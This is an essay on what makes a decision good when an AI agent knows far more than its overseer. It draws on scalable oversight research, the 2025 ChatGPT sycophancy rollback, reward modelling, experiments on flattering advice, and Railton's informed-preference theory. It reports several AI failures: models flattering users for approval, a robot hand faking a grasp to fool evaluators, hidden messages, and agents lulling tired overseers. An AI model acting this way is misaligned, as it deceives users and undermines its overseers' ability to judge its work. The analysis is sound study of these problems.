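# Defining a good decision when the overseer knows far less than the agent

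## Why a good decision is hard to define for a less capable overseer

People often hand decisions to someone who knows more than they do. A patient lets a surgeon choose the operation, and a retired couple lets a fund manager invest their savings. In economics and law, the agent is the one who makes or proposes the decision, and the principal is the one whose interests are at stake. The agent may be a person, a firm or an AI system. The overseer is whoever judges the agent's decisions. This is usually the principal, but a parent oversees a child's doctor, and a company's staff oversee an AI model that other people will use.

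Such arrangements mostly work, because the overseer can usually tell in the end whether the decision was good, for example by whether a knee bends again. AI researchers have described a harder case, in which the agent knows far more than the overseer and also reasons far better. The overseer then cannot tell at the time whether the agent's choices were good, and may never be able to. Research on how to supervise such systems is called scalable oversight. Most of it concerns how a weaker party could find out that a decision is good. A prior question is what makes a decision good for the principal when the principal cannot say. Moral philosophers and judges faced that question long before AI researchers did.

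### Two ways of being behind

An agent can know more than its principal because it has seen more. For example, a mechanic who has opened an engine knows that a gasket is cracked, while the driver doesn't. The mechanic closes this gap in information by showing the driver the gasket.

When the gap is in competence rather than information, the principal could not follow the agent's reasoning even if shown everything. A beginner at chess sees the same board as a grandmaster. Even if the grandmaster names the best move and gives the lines that justify it, the beginner cannot judge whether a line left out would refute it. Disclosure is the usual remedy for a gap in information, but it does little for a gap in competence and may only give the principal more to misread.

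Theorists of scalable oversight have mostly treated the AI's lead as greater computing power, which makes it a gap in competence. Lechner, Pathak and colleagues (2026) doubt this in *Towards a Theory of Learnability via Debate*. Computer scientists widely believe that a standard theoretical machine, perhaps a quantum one, can efficiently simulate any computer that physics allows. If so, even a superhuman system is unlikely to solve the worst cases of the hardest computational problems. Where an AI seems to do so, as AlphaFold does in predicting the shapes of proteins, it has probably learned something about the cases that occur in nature. Its lead would then consist largely of learned facts, which sounds like a gap in information. But nobody can simply show the principal what a neural network has learned about proteins, as they could show a cracked gasket. If the agent can't pass on its knowledge,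 the principal is about as badly placed as they would be if they lacked competence.

### Standard and test

A standard is what makes a decision good, and a test is a procedure for trying to find out whether a decision meets that standard. For example, a fever is a body temperature above a certain value. A hand on the forehead is one test for it, and a thermometer is a better one. Breaking the thermometer doesn't change whether the patient has a fever.

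In a large example from mathematics, the AI company OpenAI published 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model on October 6, 2026, covering 372 families of related results. According to The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model*, the company had given the model roughly 4,000 problems, and most results took about as much computing as ChatGPT Pro uses in three hours of thinking.

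Mathematicians agree that a proof is a series of steps, each of which follows by logic from axioms or earlier steps. Melissa Lee, a mathematician at Monash University, stressed in Information Age's *Why OpenAI's latest results left mathematicians in shock* (2026) that a mathematical statement is true or false, with almost no ambiguity. She also told of a senior colleague who saw that one of his favourite problems had been solved, but found the paper unintelligible when he tried to read it. His failure to follow it doesn't show whether the paper is right.

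OpenAI withdrew three of the manuscripts within a day. According to Infobae's *Un error obliga a OpenAI a retirar tres estudios matemáticos* (2026), a sign error had invalidated a central argument in one and a construction on which the other two relied. The company also revised fourteen more. The faulty argument was already invalid on October 6, but people didn't know that until October 7. Expert reading, the traditional test, is slow. Kevin Buzzard of Imperial College London read thirty manuscripts in his own field, number theory, and Infobae reported that seven seemed significant to him and that only one had a formal check.

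That check is a proof in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer verify every step. About 42% of the main results had one, according to Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026). Andrew Sutherland of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology expected most of the manuscripts to be correct or fixable and some to contain errors, possibly serious ones. He worried about the majority without a Lean proof.

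An overseer who can't follow a mathematical proof can still run a Lean version of it and see whether it compiles. But the computer checks only the code, which may not match the written proof. Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026) give a simple example in *Navier-Stokes lost in translation*. The polynomial p(x) = x³ − x² − x + 1 is nonnegative whenever x ≥ −1, because p(x) = (x − 1)²(x + 1). They wrote a false proof of this using the wrong factors, (x − 1)(x + 1)², and asked a chatbot to translate it into Lean. The chatbot instead returned a correct proof with the right factors, and it compiled. An overseer who relied on that result to judge the written proof would have wrongly concluded that it was valid.

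Bastounis and colleagues found similar mismatches in a proof about the Navier–Stokes equations for fluid flow, which OpenAI had announced in September. For one estimate, the bound claimed in the paper uses four extra derivatives, while the closest Lean theorem proves a weaker bound that uses five. They do not claim that the paper is wrong. According to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up*, Hansen thinks the Lean code does reflect a solution, but a different one from the paper's. Bastounis and colleagues also argue that translating mathematical prose faithfully into code is in general harder than the halting problem, the classic example of a question that no program can answer in every case.

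These are all difficulties in testing whether a proof is valid. The colleague who gave up, the experts who spotted the error in the withdrawn manuscripts and the researchers who compared the Lean code with the paper were all looking for a valid proof, and they agree on what one is. That agreement covers only correctness. Techno-Science's *An AI produces 719 novel mathematical proofs* (2026) notes that a Lean check does not establish that a theorem is new or that it matters. Mathematicians have no definition of importance comparable to their definition of proof.

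Suppose a city asks an AI system to plan its next fifty years, and the system proposes closing the port and giving up two low-lying districts to the sea. The residents could wait fifty years to see the results, but it is unclear how they should judge them. Many who objected will have moved away or died. Those who grew up under the plan may like the city because it is the one they know, and under another plan the city would have had different residents, content with different things. Better forecasts would show how far the water will rise, but they would not settle how much a resident of 2076 counts against one of today, or whether a neighbourhood's wish to stay put should outweigh its safety. To write a program that checks city plans as Lean checks proofs, a programmer would first need a precise statement of what makes a plan good.

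### The function f

Researchers on scalable oversight have a compact way of stating their problem. In the version that Lechner and colleagues give, a function

f : X → Y

encodes our true preferences. An input x describes the state of the world, and f(x) is the action that we want in that state. The function is hard for us to compute, perhaps because the right action depends on long-term planning, and easy for an AI.

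Papers differ in how much harder the AI's problem is than those the human can solve. Early work placed the human in the class P, the problems a computer can solve in a number of steps that grows only as a power of the input size. It placed the AI's problem among the hardest in PSPACE, the class of problems that need only a modest amount of memory but may take an astronomical amount of time. Satisfiability is a simple example of how a weak party can sometimes check an answer it could not have found. Take a logical formula with 300 true-or-false variables and ask whether any assignment of values makes the whole formula true. There are 2³⁰⁰ assignments, more than anyone could ever try, but if the AI supplies one that works, a patient person can check it by hand. A "no" answer has no such simple proof. For harder questions, researchers have looked to richer procedures such as debate, in which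 two AI systems argue opposite sides before a human judge.

Lechner and colleagues divide the work into designing a training process that teaches a model to compute f and checking that a trained model does compute it. They think the field has concentrated on checking and neglected teaching. Both tasks presuppose that there is an f to compute.

In satisfiability this is harmless, because the formula and the rules of logic determine f(x) for every x, including formulas nobody has written down. What determines f(x) is much less clear when x is a city and f(x) is a plan for it. The residents' present wishes don't determine it, because they have never considered most of the choices involved, they disagree with one another, and a single resident may give different answers depending on how the question is worded. We could define f(x) as the plan they would choose under better conditions, but then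 someone has to specify the conditions, and different conditions may yield different functions. Or we could define it as the plan that is good for them whether or not they would ever choose it, but then "our true preferences" is the wrong name for f.

The formal model in Lechner and colleagues' paper takes a version of the first route. It represents the human judge as a verifier v, which takes a question and a transcript of arguments and returns a verdict. With one argument p and one reply r, the true answer to the question x is the y for which

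∃p ∀r : v(x, p, r) = y.

In words, some argument for y convinces this judge no matter what the other side replies. Each valid verifier determines exactly one function in this way, so f exists and belongs to the judge by construction. That is a reasonable assumption in a theorem. But the same paper grants that human judges err, and it studies rounds in which the verdict differs from the true verifier's. Calling a verdict an error requires a standard to compare it with. The model assumes this standard from the start, but with an actual person we can observe only the verdicts, and whether such a standard exists is the question at issue.

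### What the economics of agency leaves open

Economists have studied principals and agents for about half a century, but their typical model takes what the principal wants as given and works out how to motivate the agent. For example, an owner who wants profit hires a manager but cannot watch whether he works or shirks, so the contract cannot simply punish shirking. Instead, she ties his pay to something visible, such as sales, and may have to pay him more than the minimum he would have accepted for the job. Economists call this surplus an agency rent and use it to measure what delegation costs her.

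In 2020, researchers debated whether the principal-agent literature extends to agents much cleverer than their principals. The economist Robin Hanson had read a scenario by the AI researcher Paul Christiano as an enormous agency problem, in which AI systems extract such high rents that people end up far worse off. For *What can the principal-agent literature tell us about AI risk?*, Carlier and Davidson (2020) searched at length and spoke to several contract theorists, but found only two papers in which the principal's rationality is more limited than the agent's. According to a review they quote, in nearly all other work in behavioural contract theory the agent has psychological quirks and the principal is fully rational, usually with profit as the goal. The microeconomist Takuro Yamashita told them that economists could limit the principal's rationality instead, but had mostly been asking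 other questions. One reader complained that the post does not describe how the search was done, which is a fair criticism because the main finding is that the search found few such papers.

They also asked about principals who overlook what an agent might do. Daniel Garrett, another microeconomist, replied with an example. A principal rewards an agent for reducing carbon dioxide and assumes that the only way to do this is to capture and store it. The agent knows of a chemical reaction that would also reduce it but would indirectly kill everyone, so the principal has offered a reward for something that would kill her. Garrett thought this conclusion was so immediate that it might explain why economists seldom study such models, and he warned against inferring from the lack of models that such things cannot happen.

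Hanson objected in the comments that Carlier and Davidson had overstated his position. He had said only that the burden of argument is on those who think the AI case is radically different from the cases covered by a large and robust literature. According to another comment, ordinary agency relations are full of things the principal has not thought of, and a model can be useful even when its conclusions follow directly from its assumptions, as the supply and demand model is. Christiano told Carlier and Davidson that his scenario does not require unusual rents. Ordinary rents would gradually make AI systems rich and influential, he said, and the danger comes afterwards.

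Carlier and Davidson have the stronger case on the narrow question, because the literature hardly covers principals of this kind and so offers little evidence either way about how badly they would fare. But the dispute is about the size of a loss, which can only be measured against a payoff. Garrett's principal has a defined payoff. She fails to foresee the reaction, but it is clearly bad by her own standards, and she would abandon the contract if someone told her about it. The city's residents can be told everything about the plan and still not know how to define their own payoff.

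### Candidates for the standard

Philosophers, courts and engineers have proposed quite different standards for a good decision. The simplest is actual approval, under which a decision is good if the overseer says yes to it based on what they can see and understand. Developers who train a chatbot on its users' ratings come close to adopting this standard. Under an informed preference standard, a good decision is the one the principal would want if they had the relevant facts and reasoned well. Others define a good decision as one that a specified process of thought and discussion would eventually endorse, even if nobody can yet say what that is. And some hold that what is good doesn't depend on anyone's attitudes, so a decision can be good for a principal who would never come to want it, however much they learned and thought.

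## A ChatGPT update withdrawn in 2025 and the standard of user approval

If a decision is good whenever the overseer approves of it, then a chatbot's reply is good when the user presses the thumbs-up button. This standard is easy to apply because nobody has to work out what is good for the user. In April 2025, OpenAI released a version of ChatGPT that users in a trial had liked, and withdrew it within days.

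On Thursday, April 24, 2025, OpenAI began rolling out an update to GPT-4o, the model then used in ChatGPT, which had about 500 million users a week. It finished the rollout on Friday. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) reports that the updated model flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. The company saw a risk that this would harm people's mental health and lead them to rely on the model emotionally. On Sunday night it changed the standing instructions the model receives before each conversation, and on Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

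Researchers call this behaviour sycophancy. Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* describes a sycophantic model as one that exploits the quirks of the people who evaluate it, so that its replies look better without improving.

OpenAI trains its chat models partly by reinforcement learning. The model writes several replies to a prompt, reward signals score them, and training makes high-scoring replies more likely. The signals cover whether a reply is correct, helpful and safe, whether it follows the Model Spec (OpenAI's published description of how its models should behave) and whether users like it. The April update added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. It also changed how the model used its memory of past chats and brought in newer data. Each change had looked beneficial on its own. OpenAI believes that together they weakened its primary reward signal, which had been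 limiting sycophancy, and that the ratings probably made the problem worse because users sometimes favour agreeable replies. The company's first account, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, blamed too much attention to short-term feedback. Neither account reports an experiment that removed one change at a time, so it is uncertain how much the ratings contributed.

Before the release, the model had done well on OpenAI's standard sets of test prompts. It had also done well in an A/B test, in which a small number of users got the new version and the company compared their ratings and usage with everyone else's. Some expert testers, who chat with each new model at length, said it felt slightly off. None of the formal tests measured sycophancy, although the Model Spec discourages it. OpenAI gave more weight to its users' approval than to its testers' unease, and later said this was the wrong decision.

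OpenAI promised to block future releases over problems of behaviour even when A/B tests look good. That policy makes sense only if a reply can be bad even when the people who receive it like it. A defender of the approval standard could argue that approval corrected the mistake in the end, since the complaints after the launch were also user verdicts. The defender could add that the trial was small and that a thumbs-up for one reply is a poor guide to how someone will feel about the chatbot after a month. OpenAI's first remedy fits this defence, since the company promised to give more weight to long-term satisfaction, which is a later form of approval.

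### How ratings become a reward function

Reinforcement learning needs a reward function, which gives each outcome a number. *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (2018) points out that Atari games come with a score, whereas answering emails or running a business does not. Reinforcement learning from human feedback addresses this by fitting a reward function to people's judgments.

In the usual version, a rater sees two replies to the same prompt, y₁ and y₂, and picks one. Developers then look for a function r such that

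P(rater prefers y₁ to y₂) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r(y₁) − r(y₂))).

If the two replies have equal reward, the formula predicts an even split. If y₁'s reward is higher by 2, it predicts that raters will choose y₁ about 88% of the time. The developers choose the r that makes the raters' actual choices most probable. They then train the chatbot to write replies that score highly on r, usually with a penalty for drifting too far from the original model. Developers can use thumbs-up data in the same way, by training a function to predict how likely a reply is to get a thumbs-up.

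The function r predicts which reply raters will choose, and no one records at any point whether a reply was good. If raters tend to choose the more flattering of two equally accurate replies, a correct r will score flattery higher, and the second stage will produce more of it.

Researchers have known about this weakness since the method's early days. In 2017 a team from OpenAI and DeepMind, including Christiano, trained simulated robots from people's choices between short video clips. One robot hand was supposed to learn to grasp a ball, but it learned to hover between the ball and the camera so that it only appeared to be grasping it, and the evaluators approved. The researchers dealt with this by adding visual cues that made depth easier to judge. They could do so because they could tell that the hand wasn't grasping the ball, but it is harder to check advice on whether to apologise to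 a sister.

### Experiments on flattering advice

In *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) studied advice of that kind. They first gave 11 AI models 11,587 prompts and found that the models endorsed users' actions 49% more often than people did. The prompts included 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a quarrel and ask whether they were in the wrong. The forum had ruled against the poster every time, but the models sided with the poster in 51% of cases.

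Three experiments with 2,405 American participants then tested how such replies affect people. In two of them, participants imagined themselves in one of four quarrels from the forum, without knowing how it had ruled, and read a reply that either endorsed their conduct or agreed with the forum. One of these also varied how warm and human the reply sounded, and the other varied whether participants believed a person or an AI had written it. In the third experiment, participants recalled a real conflict of their own and discussed it over eight turns with a version of GPT-4o that took one side or the other. The table gives the estimated effect of flattering advice compared with critical advice, in points on a seven-point scale.

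| | Imagined quarrel, tone varied (804 people) | Imagined quarrel, stated author varied (801) | Own conflict, live chat (800) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Belief that one was in the right | +2.07 | +1.55 | +1.03 |
| Willingness to repair the relationship | −1.34 | −1.04 | −0.49 |
| Rated quality of the advice | +0.64 | +0.90 | +0.46 |
| Likelihood of asking the same adviser again | +0.83 | +0.96 | +0.61 |

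Participants also wrote to the other person in the quarrel. Of those who had read critical advice, 75% apologised or admitted fault, compared with 50% of those who had read flattering advice. People who believed that an AI had written the advice trusted it less, but it swayed them just as much. Many participants described the flattering model as objective, fair or honest.

By the approval standard, the flattering advice was better in all three experiments. Whether it was actually worse depends on what we compare it with. An earlier version of the paper, released under the same title (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2025), shows that the critical model in the live chats was instructed to treat the user's actions as "unreasonable, unjustified, and morally unacceptable". The experiments therefore compared praise with condemnation, and some of the difference may come from the condemnation. Cheng and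 colleagues acknowledge that they had no neutral version, and explain that people often took neutral replies as approval. Also, nobody knew who was right in the participants' own conflicts, so a participant who came away more convinced of being right may have been correct.

The imagined quarrels can be judged against the forum's ruling, but that is also an opinion, given by strangers who had heard one side. The experiments measured willingness to apologise, which mostly benefits the other party. Cheng and colleagues think that uncritical affirmation may leave people worse off than no advice, but they did not test this. They did show that people rate advice more highly when it agrees with them, and that people's views of their own conduct move towards what the adviser said.

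Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, also cite a study of real conversations with Anthropic's Claude in which users' beliefs, values or actions lost touch with reality while the users rated the conversations favourably. Their own paper focuses on people who supervise AI agents at work and must approve so many actions that they tire and begin to approve plans they have barely read. If developers then train the agent on those approvals, it may learn to write confident summaries that are easy to skim, which would make its overseers even less careful. Mitchell and colleagues present this loop as a possibility and have not measured it. If it did occur, the approval standard would provide no grounds for objecting, because it treats tired and careful approvals as equal.

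### Picking the best-looking option

Even an honest judge with no taste for flattery will overrate whatever they pick from a long list. Suppose that an agent can offer 1,000 plans. Their true values V follow a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The judge sees S = V + E, where the error E is also normal, has standard deviation 3 and is unrelated to V. The apparent values then have a standard deviation of

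√(1² + 3²) = √10 ≈ 3.16.

The highest of 1,000 draws from a normal distribution lies on average 3.24 standard deviations above the mean, so the best-looking plan will appear to be worth about 3.24 × 3.16 ≈ 10.2. Only a tenth of the variance in S comes from V, and so

E[V | S = s] = s × 1/(1 + 9) = s/10.

The chosen plan is therefore worth about 1.0 on average, and nine-tenths of the value the judge saw in it was error. A perfect judge would have picked a plan worth about 3.2.

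Still, the judge did better than someone choosing at random, who would get 0 on average. Given a million plans, the same judge would pick one worth about 1.5. If nine judges make independent errors of this size, the error in their average rating has a standard deviation of only 1, and the plan they rate highest out of 1,000 is worth about 2.3. As long as the errors are random, more plans and more judges both improve the result.

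Errors that the agent can produce on purpose are different. In a ten-sentence reply, each useful sentence might add 1 to the reply's true value and 1 to the user's rating, while each flattering sentence adds nothing to the value and 2 to the rating. The top-rated reply would then be ten flattering sentences, with a rating of 20 and a value of 0. If the agent chose between useful and flattering by coin toss for each sentence, the average value would be 5. A more powerful search here only finds the worthless reply sooner. Asking more users doesn't help either, because they all overrate flattery in the same way. When a company fits a reward function to ratings from many people, their individual errors largely cancel out, leaving the errors they share, which training can teach a model to exploit.

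### When approval would be enough

Christiano has named a condition under which approval would suffice. The overseer must know everything the agent knows about how good a proposed action is. Arbital's *Informed oversight*, an entry in an online reference work on AI alignment, states a formal version. Agent A proposes an action y and receives as its reward B(y), the verdict of the overseer B. The action's true value is U(y). Approval works if B(y) is an efficient estimate of U(y) relative to A, which means that A cannot predict whether the verdict will be too high or too low. Then for every action

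E_A[B(y)] = E_A[U(y)],

where E_A is the expectation given what A knows. The action that A expects the overseer to like most is then also the one it expects to be best. The overseer may make plenty of mistakes, provided that the agent could not have seen them coming.

The condition can fail even when the overseer is cleverer than the agent. In one of Arbital's examples, the agent solves a Sudoku puzzle that has many solutions and submits only a few of the squares. The overseer can also solve the puzzle, but may find a different solution, and so can't tell whether the agent's squares belong to a valid one. The agent could resolve this by submitting the rest. In another example, the agent must supply pictures of cats that contain no hidden messages. Only the agent knows whether it has hidden a message, so the overseer has to give all the pictures the same score. According to a comment on the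 entry, someone can prove that a picture is bad by revealing the message, but there is no short proof that a picture is good, so an honest agent has no such proof to offer.

When the overseer knows far less than the agent, the condition fails from the start. Disclosure doesn't restore it if she lacks the competence to understand what is disclosed. Christiano's example is an agent that defends a computer system from attackers. Its overseer may see every bit that crosses the network and learn almost nothing from them. She could refuse to approve anything she doesn't understand, but she would then lose all the advice that works for reasons she can't understand, which is much of the agent's value. Another approach is to interpret her verdicts with a model of what she believed when she gave them.

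Someone who asks ChatGPT about a quarrel sees the whole reply, but the condition still fails because they don't see what the model would have told the other person, or how much its training favoured replies that people in their position enjoy.

Christiano's condition also makes sense only if approval is a test of whether a decision is good. The equation compares two functions, B and U. If approval were instead the standard for a good decision, B and U would be the same function, and the condition would hold for any overseer, however ignorant or tired. No overseer could approve of a bad action, so there would be no reason to want a better-informed overseer.

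### The authority of a person's own verdict

A defender of approval may ask who should judge instead. The people who liked the April update were mostly talking about their own lives, and OpenAI overruled them by citing a document it had written itself. The company seems to have recognized some of this difficulty. In the statement announcing the withdrawal, it said that users should have more control over how ChatGPT behaves, where safe and feasible, and promised them a choice of default personalities.

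John Stuart Mill gave a version of this defence in *On Liberty* (1859), where he argued that the most ordinary person knows their own feelings and circumstances far better than anyone else can. If a woman says that her job makes her miserable, no careers adviser can correct her. In some matters, a thing is arguably good simply because the person likes it. For example, someone who enjoyed a song is not mistaken just because a musicologist finds it trite.

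But this authority covers only what a person has lived through, not what will happen next or what other people feel. The woman with the miserable job has no special knowledge of whether the next one will be better. A man who asks a chatbot whether he was wrong to miss his brother's wedding is trying to find something out, and he may not like the answer. If an answer were good just because he liked it, he would have had no reason to ask. His brother's good is also at stake, and the man has no authority to define it.

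Mill held that a person's own good is a reason to argue or plead with them, but not to force them. Arguing makes sense only if the person may be mistaken, so Mill did not base his case for liberty on the claim that people are always right about their own good. If a man spends his savings on a boat, his friends may be right that he will regret it, but they still have no right to stop him. The decision is his to make, but that does not make it a good one.

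The principal's right to decide matters a great deal when the agent is much more capable than the principal, and it rules out acting behind the principal's back. But it doesn't help the agent choose what to recommend. The approval standard doesn't help either, because the principal's verdict depends partly on what the agent says. Cheng and colleagues randomly assigned participants to a flattering or a critical model, and the two groups came away with different views of their own conduct. An agent that aimed to recommend whatever its principal would approve of could often choose the recommendation first and then get the principal to approve it.

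A person's verdicts can also conflict. At the end of the live chats, Cheng and colleagues told each participant that the model's stance was part of the experiment and not a real judgement of them. Someone who had just praised the model for its fairness may well have wanted to take that back. Cheng and colleagues suspect that people would like flattery less if they recognized it, though they did not test this. Both verdicts would be the participant's own, and the natural reason to prefer the second is that the participant knew more when giving it. Anyone who accepts that reason has given up actual approval as the standard.

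## Railton's dehydrated traveller and the fully informed adviser

Many moral philosophers define what is good for a person by the person's informed preferences instead of their actual ones. They use the term "idealisation" for the imagined improvement in the person's knowledge or reasoning.

Peter Railton's *Moral Realism* (1986) describes Lonnie, a traveller abroad who feels miserable and homesick. He craves milk because it is familiar and he wants to settle his stomach. He doesn't know that he is dehydrated, which travellers often can't tell from how they feel. Milk is hard to digest and would make him worse. Plenty of clear fluid would soon make him better and ease his homesickness, though he would find it distasteful. Railton imagines a second version of Lonnie, Lonnie-Plus, who knows all this. Lonnie-Plus would want Lonnie to drink clear fluids, so on Railton's account clear fluids are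 good for Lonnie.

Lonnie would have approved of a companion who fetched him milk, but the milk would have made him sicker. A doctor might say that the companion chose badly because health is good for everyone. Railton agrees that the choice was bad, but he starts from Lonnie's own wants and corrects the ignorance behind them, without assuming that anything is good for everyone. Someone with a different body, history or temperament may therefore have a different good.

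### From wants to informed wants

On the simplest theory of this kind, a thing is good for someone if and only if they want it. Sobel (2009), in *Subjectivism and Idealization*, shows that this theory goes wrong because people can want things that are bad for them and fail to want things that would be good for them. A woman may long to marry her high-school sweetheart even though the two are incompatible and the marriage would make her unhappy. Someone who has never tasted pineapple may have no desire for it, although they would love it.

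The Victorian philosopher Henry Sidgwick considered a better definition in *The Methods of Ethics*. It defines a person's future good on the whole as what they would now desire if they accurately foresaw the consequences of every course open to them and fully imagined what those consequences would be like. The second condition matters because a smoker can recite the figures for lung cancer and still feel nothing about them. Sidgwick asked for a forecast that was "emotional as well as intellectual". He noticed that this definition makes no value judgement and refers only to facts, including facts about what someone would want. He did not fully accept it, because he thought common sense also treats a person's good as something they rationally ought to pursue, even when they want something else more.

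Richard Brandt, an American moral philosopher, turned the forecast into a procedure in 1979. In cognitive psychotherapy, as he called it, a person repeatedly and vividly calls to mind every fact that could affect a given desire. This needs no therapist, and nobody may tell the person that the desire is shameful or noble, since the procedure must be free of value judgments. Brandt called the desires that survive or arise in this process rational, and proposed to define "good" in terms of them. For example, a woman might avoid all dogs because one bit her as a child. Her fear is irrational if it would fade once she had dwelt often enough on how seldom dogs bite, but by this definition it is rational if no fact would shift it.

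Brandt limited the facts to those that the science of the person's day accepts or that publicly accessible evidence supports. Loeb (1995), in *Full-Information Theories of Individual Good*, objected that a person's good would then vary implausibly with the state of science. For example, citrus fruit was good for sailors with scurvy long before physicians agreed that it was.

Railton drops the limit and gives the idealised person unlimited powers of thought and imagination, and complete knowledge of their own body, mind, circumstances and history, including the laws that govern them. This person also makes no mistakes in choosing means to their ends. Railton calls the actual person A and the idealised one A+.

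### Advice to the actual person

A's good can differ from what A+ would want for himself, because A+ has changed so much that many of his wants no longer suit A. Lonnie-Plus doesn't want to see a doctor, because he already knows anything a doctor could tell him, but Lonnie knows none of it and would do well to see one. Shemmer (2011), in *Full Information, Well-Being, and Reasonable Desires*, describes an informed self who has tasted many fine wines and wants an expensive bottle. He doesn't want his actual self to want it, because he knows that his actual self has an untrained palate and would get too little pleasure from the bottle to justify its price.

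Railton therefore treats A+ as an adviser. In *Facts and Values* (1986), he defines a person's good as "what he would want himself to want, or to pursue", if he considered his present situation with full and vivid information and without errors of reasoning. In short,

X is good for A if and only if A+ would want A to want X,

where A+ imagines finding himself in A's actual condition. Lonnie-Plus takes into account that Lonnie dislikes clear fluids, how hard it would be for him to get used to them, and which drinks he can buy.

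The phrase "want to want" creates its own complication, because wanting something can have effects besides getting it. An insomniac who tries hard to sleep may lie awake because he is trying. His informed self might want him to stop wanting sleep, even though sleep is still good for him. Railton allows for some of this by speaking more generally of what A should seek, and by noting that Lonnie-Plus may want only that Lonnie act in a way that would get him the fluids. The definition works only if we separate what A+ wants A to get from the state of mind that A+ thinks would help A get it.

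On Railton's view, water is good for Lonnie because of facts about his body, his tastes and his surroundings, not because Lonnie-Plus would want him to drink it. Those same facts are why Lonnie-Plus would want him to drink it. The definition uses Lonnie-Plus to pick out which of the many facts about Lonnie bear on his good, namely those that would lead Lonnie-Plus to want something for him. The relevance of these facts therefore still depends on a disposition to want. Zhuang (2025), in *An Objection to Railton's Full-Information Analysis of Non-Moral Value*, doubts that the analysis can achieve all of Railton's goals, which include showing that values consist in natural facts independent of anyone's opinions.

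The ideal observer that Roderick Firth described in 1952 is an impartial counterpart to Lonnie-Plus. On Firth's theory, calling an act right means that such an observer would approve of it. The observer knows every non-moral fact and can vividly imagine all of them. He has no stake in the matter and no special feelings for anyone involved, and he is consistent but otherwise a normal human being. Firth left out knowledge of moral facts because the definition would be circular if the observer first had to know what was right.

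Suppose Lonnie and a sicker traveller find only one bottle of water. The ideal observer would probably give it to the sicker traveller. Lonnie-Plus, asked what he would want in Lonnie's place, might well want it for Lonnie. These answers don't contradict each other, because Railton's definition covers only what is good for one person, which he calls non-moral goodness. It leaves open what that person ought to do when others need the same thing. Railton gives a separate account of moral rightness, which counts everyone's interests equally.

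### Comparing lives from the inside

For choices larger than what to drink, such as a career or way of life, A+ must compare whole lives, and some philosophers doubt that one mind could do this. Sobel (1994), in *Full Information Accounts of Well-Being*, argues that the approach is unworkable. The adviser needs to know what each life is like to live, and a written report may not convey this. If he learns it by living one life after another, his experience of the earlier lives changes how he experiences the later ones. In Sobel's example, someone who has already had many kisses can't experience another as a person who has never kissed anyone would.

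Even if we wiped the adviser's memory before each life and restored all the memories at the end, he would have to judge lives that had shaped his tastes and values in opposite directions, and it is unclear which tastes he would judge them by. Connie Rosati illustrates this objection with the choice between a life of sympathetic attention to others and a life of resolute obtuseness. Norlin (1995), reviewing her paper, contrasts this with choosing between two flavours of ice cream, because eating one flavour doesn't give a person new tastes. To be fully appreciated, each life has to be lived by a certain sort of person. An adviser who could become both sorts might have no settled character from which to prefer either life.

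The adviser also cannot always settle the matter by counting his own verdicts. Suppose he lives as a monk, then a farmer, then a sailor. After the monastery he ranks the lives monk, farmer, sailor; after the farm, farmer, sailor, monk; and after the sea, sailor, monk, farmer. He then ranks the monk's life above the farmer's in two of the three verdicts, the farmer's above the sailor's in two, and the sailor's above the monk's in two.

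Norlin replies that Rosati has shown only that trying to imagine such an adviser leads to difficult problems, not that one is impossible. He also points out that her argument applies only if full information means everything there is to know about a person's options. If it means everything the person is capable of knowing, a similar account might survive, perhaps even one that Rosati would accept. Others have replied that an adviser with a good enough memory could hold several points of view at once, or could judge a life well from an accurate description without having lived it. A defender can also accept that some lives have no ranking. If two equally well-informed versions of a woman would disagree, one recommending the convent and the other the stage, perhaps neither life is better for her.

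I find that last reply plausible for the odd close call, but it weakens the account if most large choices turn out that way.

 

### How someone presents the facts

Velleman (1988), in *Brandt's Definition of "Good"*, raised a different difficulty that applies even to a single choice. The effect of a fact on someone's desires depends on how they take it in. A couple thinking of buying an old house by the sea could read a surveyor's report, watch a film of the coast in summer, or spend a stormy night in the attic. All three may be accurate, yet each may leave them with a different desire. Brandt's instruction to picture the facts vividly and repeatedly doesn't help, because it strengthens the effect of whichever presentation they started with.

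A defender could require the couple to go through every accurate presentation, but the order and the time spent on each may affect the result. A more cautious defender would count only wants that would emerge however someone presented the facts. Lonnie's case probably passes this test, since it is hard to think of an honest account of dehydration that would make Lonnie-Plus recommend milk. The house by the sea may not pass, and in that case the theory leaves open whether buying it would be good for the couple.

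### Why listen to the informed self

Even if A+ has clear wants, A may ask why they should matter to him. Loeb traces the appeal of full-information theories to two separate thoughts: that a person's good must depend on something in that person, since otherwise it is hard to see why they should take an interest in it, and that better-informed people judge better. The theories try to respect both thoughts, but the two are in tension, because each addition to A+'s knowledge makes him a better judge and may also make him less like A. Loeb therefore questions what authority A+'s wants have over A.

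Rosati presses the same point with the example of a woman who freely tells her friends their faults. Her adviser must be able to empathize with her friends to understand how this hurts them, and he may then want her to be gentler. But if she lacks empathy herself, she may not care what an empathetic adviser wants, just as someone who hates chocolate need not care that an imaginary chocolate-lover would order chocolate pie.

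Railton's refinement deals with the pie, because an adviser who considers the woman's actual tastes wouldn't recommend it, but it doesn't clearly deal with her bluntness. Beaulieu, in *The normative authority of our fully informed judgments*, answers a related argument of Rosati's by counting people's ideals among their motives. The adviser's wish then connects with something the blunt woman already cares about if she would like to become kinder, but it may not if she has no such ideal. According to Shemmer, Rosati herself allows that the informed self can have authority as long as its standpoint addresses the concerns that made us look for a better view.

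The informed self, A+, might also look down on the actual self, A. Sobel suggested in 1994 that A+, having known far richer lives, might see a return to A's condition much as we would see severe brain damage, and might even prefer that A were dead. Few people would conclude that death would therefore be good for A. One could reply that A+ is reacting to his own loss, which A never suffers, but knowing this need not stop A+ from feeling horror, and the theory defines A's good by what A+ would want.

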